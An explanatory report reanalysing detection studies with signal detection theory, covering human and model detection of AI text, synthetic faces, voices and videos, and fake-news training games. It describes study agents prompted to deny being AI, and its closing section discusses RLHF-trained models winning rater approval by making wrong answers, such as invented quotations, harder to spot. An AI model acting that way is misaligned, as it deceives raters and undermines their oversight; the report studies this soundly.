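In many studies, people asked whether an AI wrote a text are right about half the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicions of AI authorship in book reviews, cites earlier work in which people were 50–52% accurate on self-presentations (six experiments, 4,600 people) and 46.6% accurate on poems. If half the texts were AI-written and readers favored neither answer, these figures correspond to d' values between −0.17 and 0.10.

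A d' near zero can mean that the texts contain no usable clues, so the curves for human and AI texts coincide for every possible reader. It can also mean that readers overlook or misinterpret clues that are there. Teaching people to read more carefully can help only in the second case.

One way to find out is to give the same texts to a different judge, as Hager and colleagues did with the Turing test transcripts. If the new judge succeeds, the texts contain clues, but we learn much less from a failure, because a third judge might still succeed. Two studies from 2026 also compared the clues in the texts with the clues people relied on.

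### Correct answers to strange stories

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, a set of short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each with a question about what a character thinks or means. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote answers, and the researchers did not ask the models to sound human. They kept only the correct answers, so that nobody could identify an AI answer by a misreading of the story, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same question.

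Each of 3,824 people then judged one pair. Half had to pick the answer written by AI (the AI task), and the other half had to pick the answer written by a person (the Human task). GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs, each on those that contained its own answers.

This task is a forced choice, but Zhao and colleagues computed d' as z(H) − z(F) without dividing by √2. The last column of the table gives the corrected values, which are on the same scale as those for the Turing test.

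| Judge | AI answers by | Task | Published d' | d' divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People | GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human | −1.11 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 2.09 | 1.48 |
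| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human | 2.01 | 1.42 |

People did better than chance in all four conditions, but barely so when they had to pick out the human text in the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 did far better on the same pairs, with scores close to the highest the method allows. Even a judge who was always right would have scored only 2.56, because the researchers computed d' for each pair from four judgments in each order and corrected rates of 0 and 1.

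### What the texts gave away

To measure the clues in the texts, the researchers described each answer by 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, redundancy, detail and conversational tone. They chose these features from the reasons judges gave for their decisions. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, that used the differences between two answers to predict which one a person had written. It identified the human answer in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, more redundant and nearly free of typos. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best remaining clues were dense punctuation and the lack of typos.

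So the answers did contain clues. With 12 features and about 120 pairs of each kind, a classifier can seem more accurate than it is by fitting chance patterns in the sample, but GPT-5 identified its own answers without any labelled examples, which confirms the result.

Fewer clues in the texts could explain most of the decline in people's scores in the AI task but not in the Human task. Under the forced-choice formula, the classifier's d' fell by roughly a third, from about 3.0 to about 2.0. If people had kept using the same share of the available information, their published scores would have fallen from 1.36 to about 0.9 in the AI task and from 1.10 to about 0.75 in the Human task. The observed score in the AI task, 0.77 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.99), is compatible with the predicted 0.9, but the observed score in the Human task, 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48), is well below the predicted 0.75. This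 is a rough calculation, because d' is hard to estimate precisely from an accuracy close to 100% and the two series used different human answers as well as different models.

### What readers relied on

The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to people's choices, to see which features predicted that a reader would call an answer human. They compared the two models' weights using two measures. Overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much readers relied on the informative features, regardless of whether they interpreted them correctly. Alignment, which runs from −1 to 1, also accounts for the direction of each feature. A reader who relied on exactly the right features but interpreted each one backwards would have an overlap of 1 and an alignment of −1.

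| Judge and AI answers | Overlap, AI task | Overlap, Human task | Alignment, AI task | Alignment, Human task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| People, GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With GPT-4's answers, people relied mostly on length and correctly treated the longer answer as the machine's. With GPT-5's answers, they still gave weight to length, although it no longer distinguished human from AI answers, and they made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that readers were applying a rule they had learned from older models. In support, they found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers in the AI task and gave more weight to punctuation and typos. This fits their explanation, but frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, and they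 had no such advantage in the Human task.

Judges also explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 mostly named features that predicted its choices, but got the direction of several wrong. For example, it described detail as a sign of AI, but was more likely to judge detailed text to be human. Its stated reasons matched the weight it actually gave each feature less closely than people's did (alignment of about 0.3, against about 0.6 for people judging GPT-4's answers). A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how they decided, even when their decisions are good.

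### Why GPT-4 scored below zero

GPT-4 scored 0.79 when asked to pick the AI's answer and −1.11 when asked to pick the human's, even though both tasks used the same pairs and identifying one answer also identified the other. The scores differ because GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer in both tasks, as the weights show. The longer answer was usually its own, so this habit was usually right in the first task and wrong in the second.

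If we treat each score as real discrimination plus or minus a bias towards the AI's text, we can estimate the two separately. Half the sum of GPT-4's two scores is −0.16, so it had almost no ability to tell the sources apart. Half the difference is 0.95, which indicates a strong bias towards its own text whichever question it was asked. The AI task alone would have suggested that GPT-4 had moderate skill. For people judging GPT-5's answers, the same calculation gives 0.52 for discrimination and 0.25 for bias, so a mild preference for the machine's answer may explain part of the gap between their scores on the two tasks.

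GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first, with a c of −0.72 in the AI task and −0.37 in the Human task. In the AI task, this means it chose the first answer about 87% of the time when the AI had written it and about 63% of the time when the human had. If the AI's answer had always come first, GPT-4 would have looked about 87% accurate instead of about 62%. People judging the same pairs showed no reliable preference for either position.

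### Teammates nobody had announced

Zhao's readers knew that one of the two answers came from an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, studied people who had no such warning. They put 786 participants into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat, in which the group ranked survival equipment, debated a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The agents were prompted to write casually, make small spelling mistakes and deny being an AI. Some agents were supportive, and others argued with everyone.

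Participants believed they were working with other participants. The researchers waited until after the chat to ask whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. Participants said "AI" for 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the real people. That gives a d' of 0.117, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257.

I think participants in Yan and colleagues' study could tell AI from human teammates, but very poorly. The paper concludes that they did no better than chance, but the interval around its estimate only just includes zero. Participants also rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale, and the AI agents averaged 5.10 while the people averaged 5.40. This gap is statistically reliable and amounts to nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, which suggests that participants did notice something.

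The chats contained much better clues. The researchers trained a classifier on ten features of each teammate's messages and tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups with two humans and one agent, it picked out the agent 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.983, equivalent to a d' of about 3.0. Leaving out response times made no real difference.

The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. They also scored higher on a measure of conversational language, which fits their instructions to be casual. Participants took conversational language as a sign of a human, when it was one of the strongest signs of an agent. They took quick replies as a sign of AI, although response times did not reliably separate agents from people in the mixed groups. The rate of function words, another strong clue, had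 no clear effect on their judgments. The measured features explained very little of what participants decided, and their verdicts were in line with how human and trustworthy a teammate had seemed.

The classifier had large advantages over the participants. It learned from more than a hundred labelled agents, all of which followed one of two prompts, while each participant met only one or two agents and did not know there was anything to look for. Its success shows that the chats contained clues. It is less certain that an unaided person could have used them within ten minutes, since few people can estimate a teammate's rate of function words while discussing survival equipment.

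Yan and colleagues' data cannot show whether a minority of participants were skilled detectors, because each participant judged only two teammates. They also computed a separate d' for each participant, and they take the clustering of these values around zero as evidence against such a minority. But someone who judged one agent and one person can score only −1.35, 0 or 1.35 after the usual correction for extreme rates. For the more than half of participants who met only humans or only agents, d' is meaningless. The lack of a correlation between these scores and knowledge of AI is uninformative for the same reason.

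### A beta of 1.065

Yan and colleagues report a β of 1.065 and describe it as a slight tendency to answer "human". But participants said "AI" for fewer than a third of the agents and about a quarter of the people, which is not a slight tendency. The criterion c, computed from the same two rates, is

c = −0.5 × [z(0.317) + z(0.276)] = −0.5 × (−0.476 − 0.595) = 0.54.

The threshold is more than half a standard deviation above the neutral point. With equal numbers of agents and people, a rater with this threshold would say "AI" about 30% of the time.

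β, the ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold, hides this because the curves nearly coincide when d' is close to zero. To reach a β of 2 with this d', participants would have needed a c of 5.9, which in practice means never saying "AI". With a d' of 1.5, the criterion they actually used would have given a β of 2.2.

When discrimination is below chance, β is misleading. Waldmann and Göttert (1989), in *Response Bias in Below-Chance Performance*, showed that its usual reading then reverses, so a value below 1, normally a sign of readiness to flag, indicates reluctance. Yan and colleagues' data include an example. In the mixed groups with a supportive agent, participants called 27.0% of the agents and 29.3% of the people AI, for a d' of −0.068. The resulting β of 0.96 would normally suggest a slight readiness to say "AI", but c is 0.58, and participants were as reluctant in these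 groups as anywhere else.

Waldmann and Göttert propose using 1/β for below-chance raters when the aim is to measure strictness. This corrects the direction of β but not its pull towards 1. Reporting c avoids both problems, and readers can compute it from any paper that gives the hit and false-alarm rates.

### What to do with "not sure"

Participants answered "not sure" for 257 of the 1,572 judgments. Yan and colleagues write that they excluded these answers from the hit and false-alarm rates, but their counts show that both rates include them in the denominator. Participants called 217 agents AI and 358 human, and were unsure about 110. The published hit rate of 0.317 is 217 divided by all 685, so the unsure answers counted as failures to flag an agent as AI. The table shows the results for each way of handling the unsure answers.

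| "Not sure" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not flagging (as published) | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 0.377 | 0.331 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counted as flagging | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The slip hardly affects d', because participants were unsure about agents and people at nearly the same rate (16% and 17%), but it affects c considerably. Participants leaned towards "human" under all three treatments, but the size of the lean depends on whether unsure responses are counted as no accusation, counted as suspicion, or excluded.

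Leaving out the "not sure" answers removes the hardest cases and could distort d' in a study where people were unsure more often about one kind of teammate. A better approach is to treat the three answers as a scale from "human" through "not sure" to "AI". The three levels give two points on the ROC curve, which are the first and last rows of the table. A line through them in z units has a slope of 0.94, close to the slope of 1 implied by the equal-width assumption, and gives an AUC of about 0.52. This treatment assumes that "not sure" means the evidence was middling. If some participants chose it because they hadn't paid attention to that teammate, their "not sure" answers don't belong on the scale.

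### What a warning would change

Leaning towards "human" made sense. Agents made up 44% of the teammates judged, so calling everyone human would have been right 56% of the time. Participants were right about 55% of the time, even if we count every "not sure" as "human". When d' is this low, calling any teammate an agent lowers expected accuracy.

Suppose the researchers had warned participants about the agents, and the warning had only removed their bias toward answering "human". With c at zero and d' unchanged, the share of agents called AI would rise from 32% to 52%, and the share of real people called AI from 28% to 48%. Someone who looked only at the agents would see a large improvement in detection, although participants would be no better at telling agents from people. A warning given before the chat might also lead people to watch for clues or question their teammates, which could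 raise d'. Yan and colleagues did not test this.

Evidence from language models suggests that expectations mainly move the criterion. When Laubrock varied the stated share of AI texts in *Represented but misread*, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average across all comparisons, while d' changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. Changing the order in which the two possible answers were named also moved the criterion, by 0.78. A warning to human readers would probably also mainly move their criterion.

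Laubrock's models also missed clues that were in the text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated students' chat messages from AI imitations with a d' of 1.73. People in a separate experiment reached an AUC of 0.82, or a d' of about 1.3. The fully trained models, given the same plain prompt, had d' values from −0.81 to 0.28. Those with negative values, like the interrogators who met GPT-4.5, must have treated signs of human writing as signs of AI.

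Showing the models 16 labelled examples before each message reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 conditions, so part of the problem was not knowing which clues indicated a human and which an AI. This knowledge may not carry over from one kind of text to another. Laubrock trained classifiers on the internal activity of several models as they read newspaper articles, then applied the classifiers to the chat messages. The classifiers tended to rank human and AI messages the wrong way round, with a d' of about −0.5. Length was similarly misleading for Zhao's readers when the AI answers came from a newer model.

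People can learn the clues too, but short lessons seem to do little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early language model, to only about 55%. In another study it cites, people who used language models every day for their own writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific evidence in the text. Those people chose to use the models, so practice may not fully explain their accuracy, but their success shows that human readers can notice at least some of the clues.

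## Synthetic faces, voices and videos: does training add skill or suspicion?

Short lessons on spotting AI text have raised accuracy only a little. Training looks more promising for images, since trained viewers in several studies correctly identified many more synthetic faces. They might have become better at telling synthetic faces from real ones, or they might just call more faces fake. Only their judgments of real faces can distinguish these explanations. Untrained performance matters too, because it varies a great deal with the medium and the software that made the fakes.

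### Before any training

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 people on faces and voices. Each person judged 40 faces, half photographs and half made with the image generator Adobe Firefly. They also judged 40 short recordings, half of real speakers and half clones of other speakers' voices. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds, and each recording played once. Participants saw a few labelled examples first, so they weren't completely untrained.

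Participants in the study by Ivory and colleagues had an average d' of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. The study treats "human" as the signal. Treating "synthetic" as the signal, as this report does, leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the criteria of −0.24 for faces and −0.07 for voices become 0.24 and 0.07. Participants were somewhat reluctant to call a face synthetic and close to neutral about voices. They flagged 57% of the synthetic faces and 26% of the real ones, and 51% of the cloned voices and 44% of the real ones.

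People who did well on faces were not reliably better on voices (correlation about 0.15), and the paper suggests that detection ability may be specific to the medium. The data are too noisy to show much either way. With 20 items of each kind, voice scores would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 by chance even if everyone were equally able, and the observed figure was 0.45. That much noise would hide most of any real relation between the two abilities.

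The voices came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which reports its own experiments on two ElevenLabs products. One generates a generic voice of a requested gender, age and accent. The other clones a particular speaker, in this case from about four minutes of recordings. One group of 50 listeners judged generic AI voices mixed with 40 human recordings, a second group judged clones mixed with the same 40 recordings, and a third judged all three kinds together. In the paper, "human" is again the signal, and the table converts the results.

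| Listeners heard | AI voices compared with people | AI voices called AI | People called AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and generic voices | Generic | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| People and clones | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All three | Generic | 61% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| All three | Clones | 30% | 28% | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The d' and c in the third row are calculated from the response rates that Lavan and colleagues report, because their published values don't match those rates. They give a d' of 2.93 for generic voices in the mixed set, with a bias towards "AI". Together these values imply that listeners called about 2% of the generic voices human, but the paper reports 39%.

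Listeners could tell generic AI voices from human ones fairly well, but could barely tell clones from real speakers. They also judged the same human recordings differently depending on the alternative, calling 19% of them AI when it was a generic voice and 38% when it was a clone.

Measured from the peak of the human curve, the threshold fell from 0.88 to 0.31. The criterion, c, changed much less, from 0.38 to 0.29, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moved along with the threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore needed as well as c to show how often listeners will mistake a real speaker for a machine.

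Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 detection studies and found that people were most successful with voices, then images, then text, but Ivory's participants found voices much harder than faces. The ranking of voices is based on three studies, and Lavan's results suggest that no such ranking will last, because two products from one company differed more (1.30 against 0.10) than Ivory's faces and voices did. Most of the reviewed studies also reported a single pooled accuracy, so their raters' bias is unknown.

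### Does 64% on real clips show suspicion?

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent video clips, half real and half AI-made, and asked whether each clip was real or AI-made. Viewers judged 64% of the real clips correctly. Sarfraz et al. take this as confirmation that people become too ready to see AI content when they know it may be present.

The figure alone isn't enough to confirm that, because it gives a false-alarm rate of 36%, which is compatible with a bias in either direction. A neutral rater misses AI clips as often as they wrongly flag real ones, so at this false-alarm rate c is negative only if viewers also caught more than 64% of the AI clips.

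They caught fewer. The AI clips came in equal numbers from three techniques. Viewers flagged 79% of the clips that animated a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those generated from a text description. The average is 57%, which gives

d' = z(0.57) − z(0.36) = 0.176 + 0.358 = 0.53

c = −0.5 × [z(0.57) + z(0.36)] = −0.5 × (0.176 − 0.358) = 0.09.

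Viewers leaned very slightly towards "real", if at all, answering "AI" for fewer than half of the clips in a set where half were AI. They may have leaned towards "AI" on nature scenes, one of the three themes, where they called about 52% of the real clips AI, along with 61% of the extended ones and at least three quarters of the animated ones.

### Five minutes of training on faces

Super-recognisers are people who score exceptionally well on tests of remembering and matching faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also better at spotting synthetic faces and whether a short lesson helps. They used 80 photographs and 80 images from StyleGAN3, which belongs to an older family of generators than Firefly. Participants saw one face at a time and answered "real" or "not real".

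The untrained groups were 63 super-recognisers, 61 Prolific workers and 62 volunteers with ordinary scores on face tests. The researchers then recruited 76 more super-recognisers and 70 more Prolific workers and gave them about five minutes of training first. These participants saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and saw the six examples again.

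| Group | Synthetic faces flagged | Real faces flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Prolific workers, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Prolific workers, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary volunteers, untrained | 30% | 44% | −0.47 | 0.38 |

The percentages for real faces are estimates worked out from each group's average d' and c.

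Without training, both ordinary groups scored below chance, with a d' near −0.48. They judged synthetic faces to be real more often than real faces, just as interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than actual people. One explanation Gray and colleagues cite is that these generators produce unusually average faces, which look real because they seem familiar. Super-recognisers scored at chance. Ivory's participants, who weren't selected for skill with faces, reached a d' of 0.85 on images from Firefly, so the generator probably matters more here than the viewer.

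Training raised d' by 0.71 for super-recognisers and by 0.42 for Prolific workers. It also lowered c by about 0.34 in both groups, a change as clearly significant as the one in d'. Training therefore appears to have added both skill and suspicion.

The false-alarm rates suggest that training added little suspicion. Super-recognisers flagged about 37% of the real faces with or without training. Their threshold stayed where it was relative to real faces, but c fell because synthetic faces came to look more suspect, which moved the midpoint between the curves up towards the threshold. Prolific workers flagged only about five percentage points more of the real faces after training. If suspicion alone had produced their 20-point gain on synthetic faces, they would have flagged about two thirds of the real ones.

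For the Prolific workers, though, training only raised accuracy to chance. They stopped judging synthetic faces as more real than photographs, but they still couldn't tell them apart. An employer screening profile pictures would benefit from training super-recognisers this way, but would gain almost nothing from training everyone else.

Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, who were given a forced choice between a real and a synthetic face. In this design, being readier to say "not real" can't improve accuracy. Super-recognisers were correct 54% of the time without training and 64% with it, while Prolific workers were correct 42% of the time without training and 48% with it. The gains in d' were 0.39 and 0.23, about half as large as in the earlier experiment, but training still had a clear effect overall. This is the paper's best evidence that some of the improvement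 is real discrimination.

The paper also checks whether training helped with many images or only a few. In the first experiment, super-recognisers' scores rose by more than ten points on 55 of the 80 synthetic faces. This is weaker evidence of improved skill than it seems, because a general readiness to say "not real" would also raise the score on every synthetic face.

Two features of the design limit the comparison. The trained and untrained participants were different people, recruited separately, so some of the difference in their results could come from who took part. Among super-recognisers, this probably made training look less effective, since the untrained group had done slightly better on some of the screening tests. Trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face (3.0 seconds against 1.6 for Prolific workers, 4.3 against 2.2 for super-recognisers). The training may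 have worked partly by making them look more carefully. An untrained group told to take its time would have shown whether it did.

The training also depends on visible faults, as Gray and colleagues acknowledge. If a generator stops producing faces with a middle tooth, that part of the training won't help people detect its images.

### Intelligence analysts: fifty fakes and seven photographs

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson on 32 United States government analysts who judge images for a living. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lecture by an expert, and then judged 40 more. The images ranged from portraits to candid group shots, and the AI-generated ones came from current image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Half of the analysts saw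 image set A before the lecture and set B after it, and the other half saw them in reverse order, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out on average.

The lecture covered five kinds of telltale flaw, including impossible anatomy, waxy textures and inconsistent shadows. It contained 50 AI images and only seven real ones. Analysts could easily learn to expect fakes from such a mixture, though the lecturer chose real images with flaws, such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-made.

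Kamali and colleagues tested whether training added skill or suspicion by computing sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) before and after it. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved by −0.12, towards "AI", but not significantly (p = 0.23).

If training had no effect on the criterion, about 23% of such studies would still show a shift at least this large. The result is therefore no evidence that the lecture made analysts suspicious, and only weak evidence that it didn't. The 95% interval for the shift, roughly −0.32 to +0.08, includes zero, but it also includes a shift almost as large as the one clearly established in the face experiment with 270 people.

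Before the lecture, analysts flagged about 36% of real images. Taking the gain in d' as given, the interval for c is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 27% to 41% afterwards. To show that the criterion did not shift, the researchers would have to set the largest acceptable shift in advance and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about four times as many analysts.

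### A fourteen-point gain that belongs to the images

The paper makes a stronger claim against suspicion, which is that training raised accuracy on real images by 14.2 percentage points. If that were right, the worry about the 50 fakes would be over. But the figure measures something else. The paper's regression coefficients give these accuracies on real images:

| Real images | Before the lecture | After the lecture |
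|---|---|---|
| Set A | 67% | 71% |
| Set B | 61% | 63% |

Accuracy rose by four points on set A and two on set B, an average of about three. The 14.2 is the regression's interaction term, which measures how much the change from the first session to the second differed between the two orders. In this design, that equals the two figures for set A minus the two for set B, or (67 + 71) − (61 + 63) = 14, so it shows that set A was easier. The headline nine-point gain in overall accuracy and the 39.8-point gain that the paper reports for portraits come from the same term. The average change in overall accuracy was about 5.5 points.

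The signal detection result still holds because it averages over the two orders, and it is consistent with the smaller gains. The coefficients imply that hits rose from about 78% to 86% while false alarms fell from 36% to 33%. These changes raise d' by 0.38 and shift c by −0.11, very close to the published values. A 14-point gain on real images, combined with the four-point gain the paper reports for AI images, would have moved c in the opposite direction.

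The lecture probably did add skill, mostly in catching AI images. The result looks rather like Gray's, where super-recognisers also caught many more fakes with training and showed no visible change on real faces. Kamali and colleagues, however, count Gray's study among the earlier ones in which training made people worse on real images, and present their own as an exception.

Practice could still explain some of the improvement. Every analyst had the lecture, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just by judging a second set of images. Five images from the lecture also appeared in the second test.

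### The Bad News game

The longest debate over whether training adds skill or suspicion concerns fake news, most of which researchers wrote without AI. In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake-news operation and gains followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The game is based on what psychologists call inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist real attempts to manipulate them.

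Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned people to play Bad News or Tetris. Before and after playing, participants rated the reliability of the same 21 tweets, 18 false and three true, on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the false tweets fell 0.60 standard deviations further among Bad News players than among Tetris players. The researchers called this clear evidence for the game, but they did not analyse ratings of the true tweets.

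In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five published studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation, and put the true tweets back into the analysis. They computed an AUC for each person from the seven-point ratings. They measured bias with B''D, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and doesn't assume bell curves. Because they treat true news as the signal, the table reverses the sign of B''D, so a negative value there means a lean towards calling items false.

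| Test | People | AUC, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey inside Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.09, −0.04 |
| 2020 trial, Bad News | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | −0.07, −0.24 |
| 2020 trial, Tetris | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | −0.03, −0.07 |
| First long-term trial, 2021, Bad News | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.16, −0.14 |
| First long-term trial, 2021, comparison group | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.21, 0.14 |
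| Go Viral! trial, 2021, game | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | −0.05, −0.21 |
| Go Viral! trial, 2021, comparison group | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | −0.08, −0.11 |

In all of these tests, players became more willing to call items false, and their shift was larger than that of any comparison group. Their AUC rose by at most 0.03. In the 2020 trial, which had supplied the clear evidence, the change in AUC was well within the range expected by chance.

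The 2019 survey seems to favour the game, since players lowered their ratings of the false items but not the true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of items. One of the two true headlines was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, which everyone had heard so often that general distrust would not change their minds about it. The false headlines were much less familiar. When later studies used obscure true and false items, such as the television ratings for the Super Bowl, belief in both fell.

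The reanalysis provides weaker evidence for the claim in its title than for the finding about bias. AUC rose reliably in the Go Viral! trial, but it rose almost as much in the comparison group. The smaller trials can't rule out a modest benefit. In the 2020 trial, the 95% interval for the change in AUC runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. The upper end would correspond to a gain of nearly 0.3 in d', not much less than the analysts gained from their lecture.

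Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) then collected new data for *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. Four teams of psychology students each ran a version of the 2020 trial, with 353 participants in all, using eight true tweets and 24 false ones. As in the original trial, Bad News players' belief in false tweets fell, this time by 0.58 standard deviations, but their belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51. AUC didn't change, and the data favoured no effect on discrimination over some effect by about eight to one. Graham and colleagues admit that their test of whether belief fell further for false tweets than for true ones was weak, with only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference even if the game had left belief in true tweets unchanged.

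They also point out that any such result could come from either of two changes, which would produce the same ratings. Players might have started to demand stronger evidence, which moves the threshold, or every tweet might have come to look less true, which moves both curves together. In either case players believe less of what is true, so the distinction matters more for fixing the game than for evaluating it.

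### What the game's defenders reply

The game's developers had found in some of their own studies that belief in true news fell too. They argued that the effect was small and variable, and more likely to reflect the particular items than general scepticism. They have also questioned the mix of true and false items in the tests. In one of their long-term experiments, which Graham and colleagues discuss, players rated true items as more reliable after the game when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. People who see 18 false tweets and three true ones may reasonably conclude that most tweets are false, and the game might strengthen that impression. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the developers, told Graham's team that a later version adds a feedback exercise after the game to discourage excessive doubt, which reportedly improved discrimination.

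The most substantial reply to the earlier reanalysis is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which used a multilevel model to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It reports that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people generally more distrustful. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes it as a direct rebuttal.

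The pooled analysis rebuts the broad claim that inoculation can't improve discrimination, since it is large enough to detect gains that a trial with 96 players would miss. It doesn't validate the original argument for Bad News, which relied on ratings of false tweets alone as evidence of skill, and the dispute over that game has continued. Two months later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reported no evidence that the game improved people's discrimination between true and false Indian headlines. Most likely, inoculation in general gives a small gain in discrimination, and Bad News in its original form, with mostly false test items, mainly produced distrust. Both sides now accept that settling the question requires measuring discrimination and bias separately.

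### The test for a training claim

A claim that training works should be based on a test with enough real items to estimate the false-alarm rate. The real items should also be as hard to judge as the fakes. If they are famous photographs or headlines that everyone knows, participants whom training has only made more suspicious will still recognize them as real, and their suspicion will look like skill. This may have happened in the 2019 survey.

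The study should then report d' and c before and after training, with an interval for each change. It should also report hit and false-alarm rates, because c can fall while people treat real items exactly as before, as the super-recognisers did. Most employers of trained raters would want d' to rise while the false-alarm rate stays steady. If d' stays flat and c falls, the course has taught people to call items synthetic more often, which simply telling them to be suspicious might also have done.

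Some change will happen without any training, since even the Tetris players became slightly more distrustful the second time. An untrained group should therefore take both tests too, and researchers should subtract its changes from the trained group's. In the 2020 trial, AUC rose by 0.02 for Bad News players and 0.01 for Tetris players, which leaves a gain of 0.01 for the game. Bias moved towards "false" by 0.17 and 0.04 respectively, which leaves a shift of 0.13.

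## Persuasive wrong answers: does training teach models to mislead raters?

Training a language model on human approval changes the outputs that people judge, whereas lectures and games change the people judging. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve, so the model can raise its approval either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

The signal in these studies is an error, so rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Some of the papers count approval as the positive response, so they call approving a wrong answer a false positive.

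### Three ways to win approval

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and a neutral rater with a d' of 1.5 checks them. The rater approves 77% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. After further training, the model is no more accurate, but approval rises to 61%. At least three changes could have caused the rise.

Training may make only the wrong answers look better. For example, the model might have learned to invent a quotation whenever it has no real evidence. The curve for wrong answers then moves towards the curve for right ones, and d' falls.

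Alternatively, a fluent and confident style may make right and wrong answers equally less suspect. Both curves then shift down by the same amount, so d' stays the same. The rater's threshold hasn't moved, but c rises because both curves are now lower relative to it.

Or the answers look the same as before, but the rater becomes less suspicious, perhaps because the model has been polite or has a good record. The rater now wants more evidence before rejecting an answer. Here c rises because the threshold itself has moved.

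| What changed | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | All answers approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 23% | 77% | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers look better by 0.6 | 44% | 77% | 61% | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| All answers look better by 0.37 | 35% | 87% | 61% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Rater's threshold rises by 0.37 | 35% | 87% | 61% | 1.5 | 0.37 |

Overall approval is 61% after each of the three changes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Approval of wrong answers helps little more, since it rises every time. Approval of right answers stays at 77% when only the wrong answers change, but the other two changes raise it to 87%.

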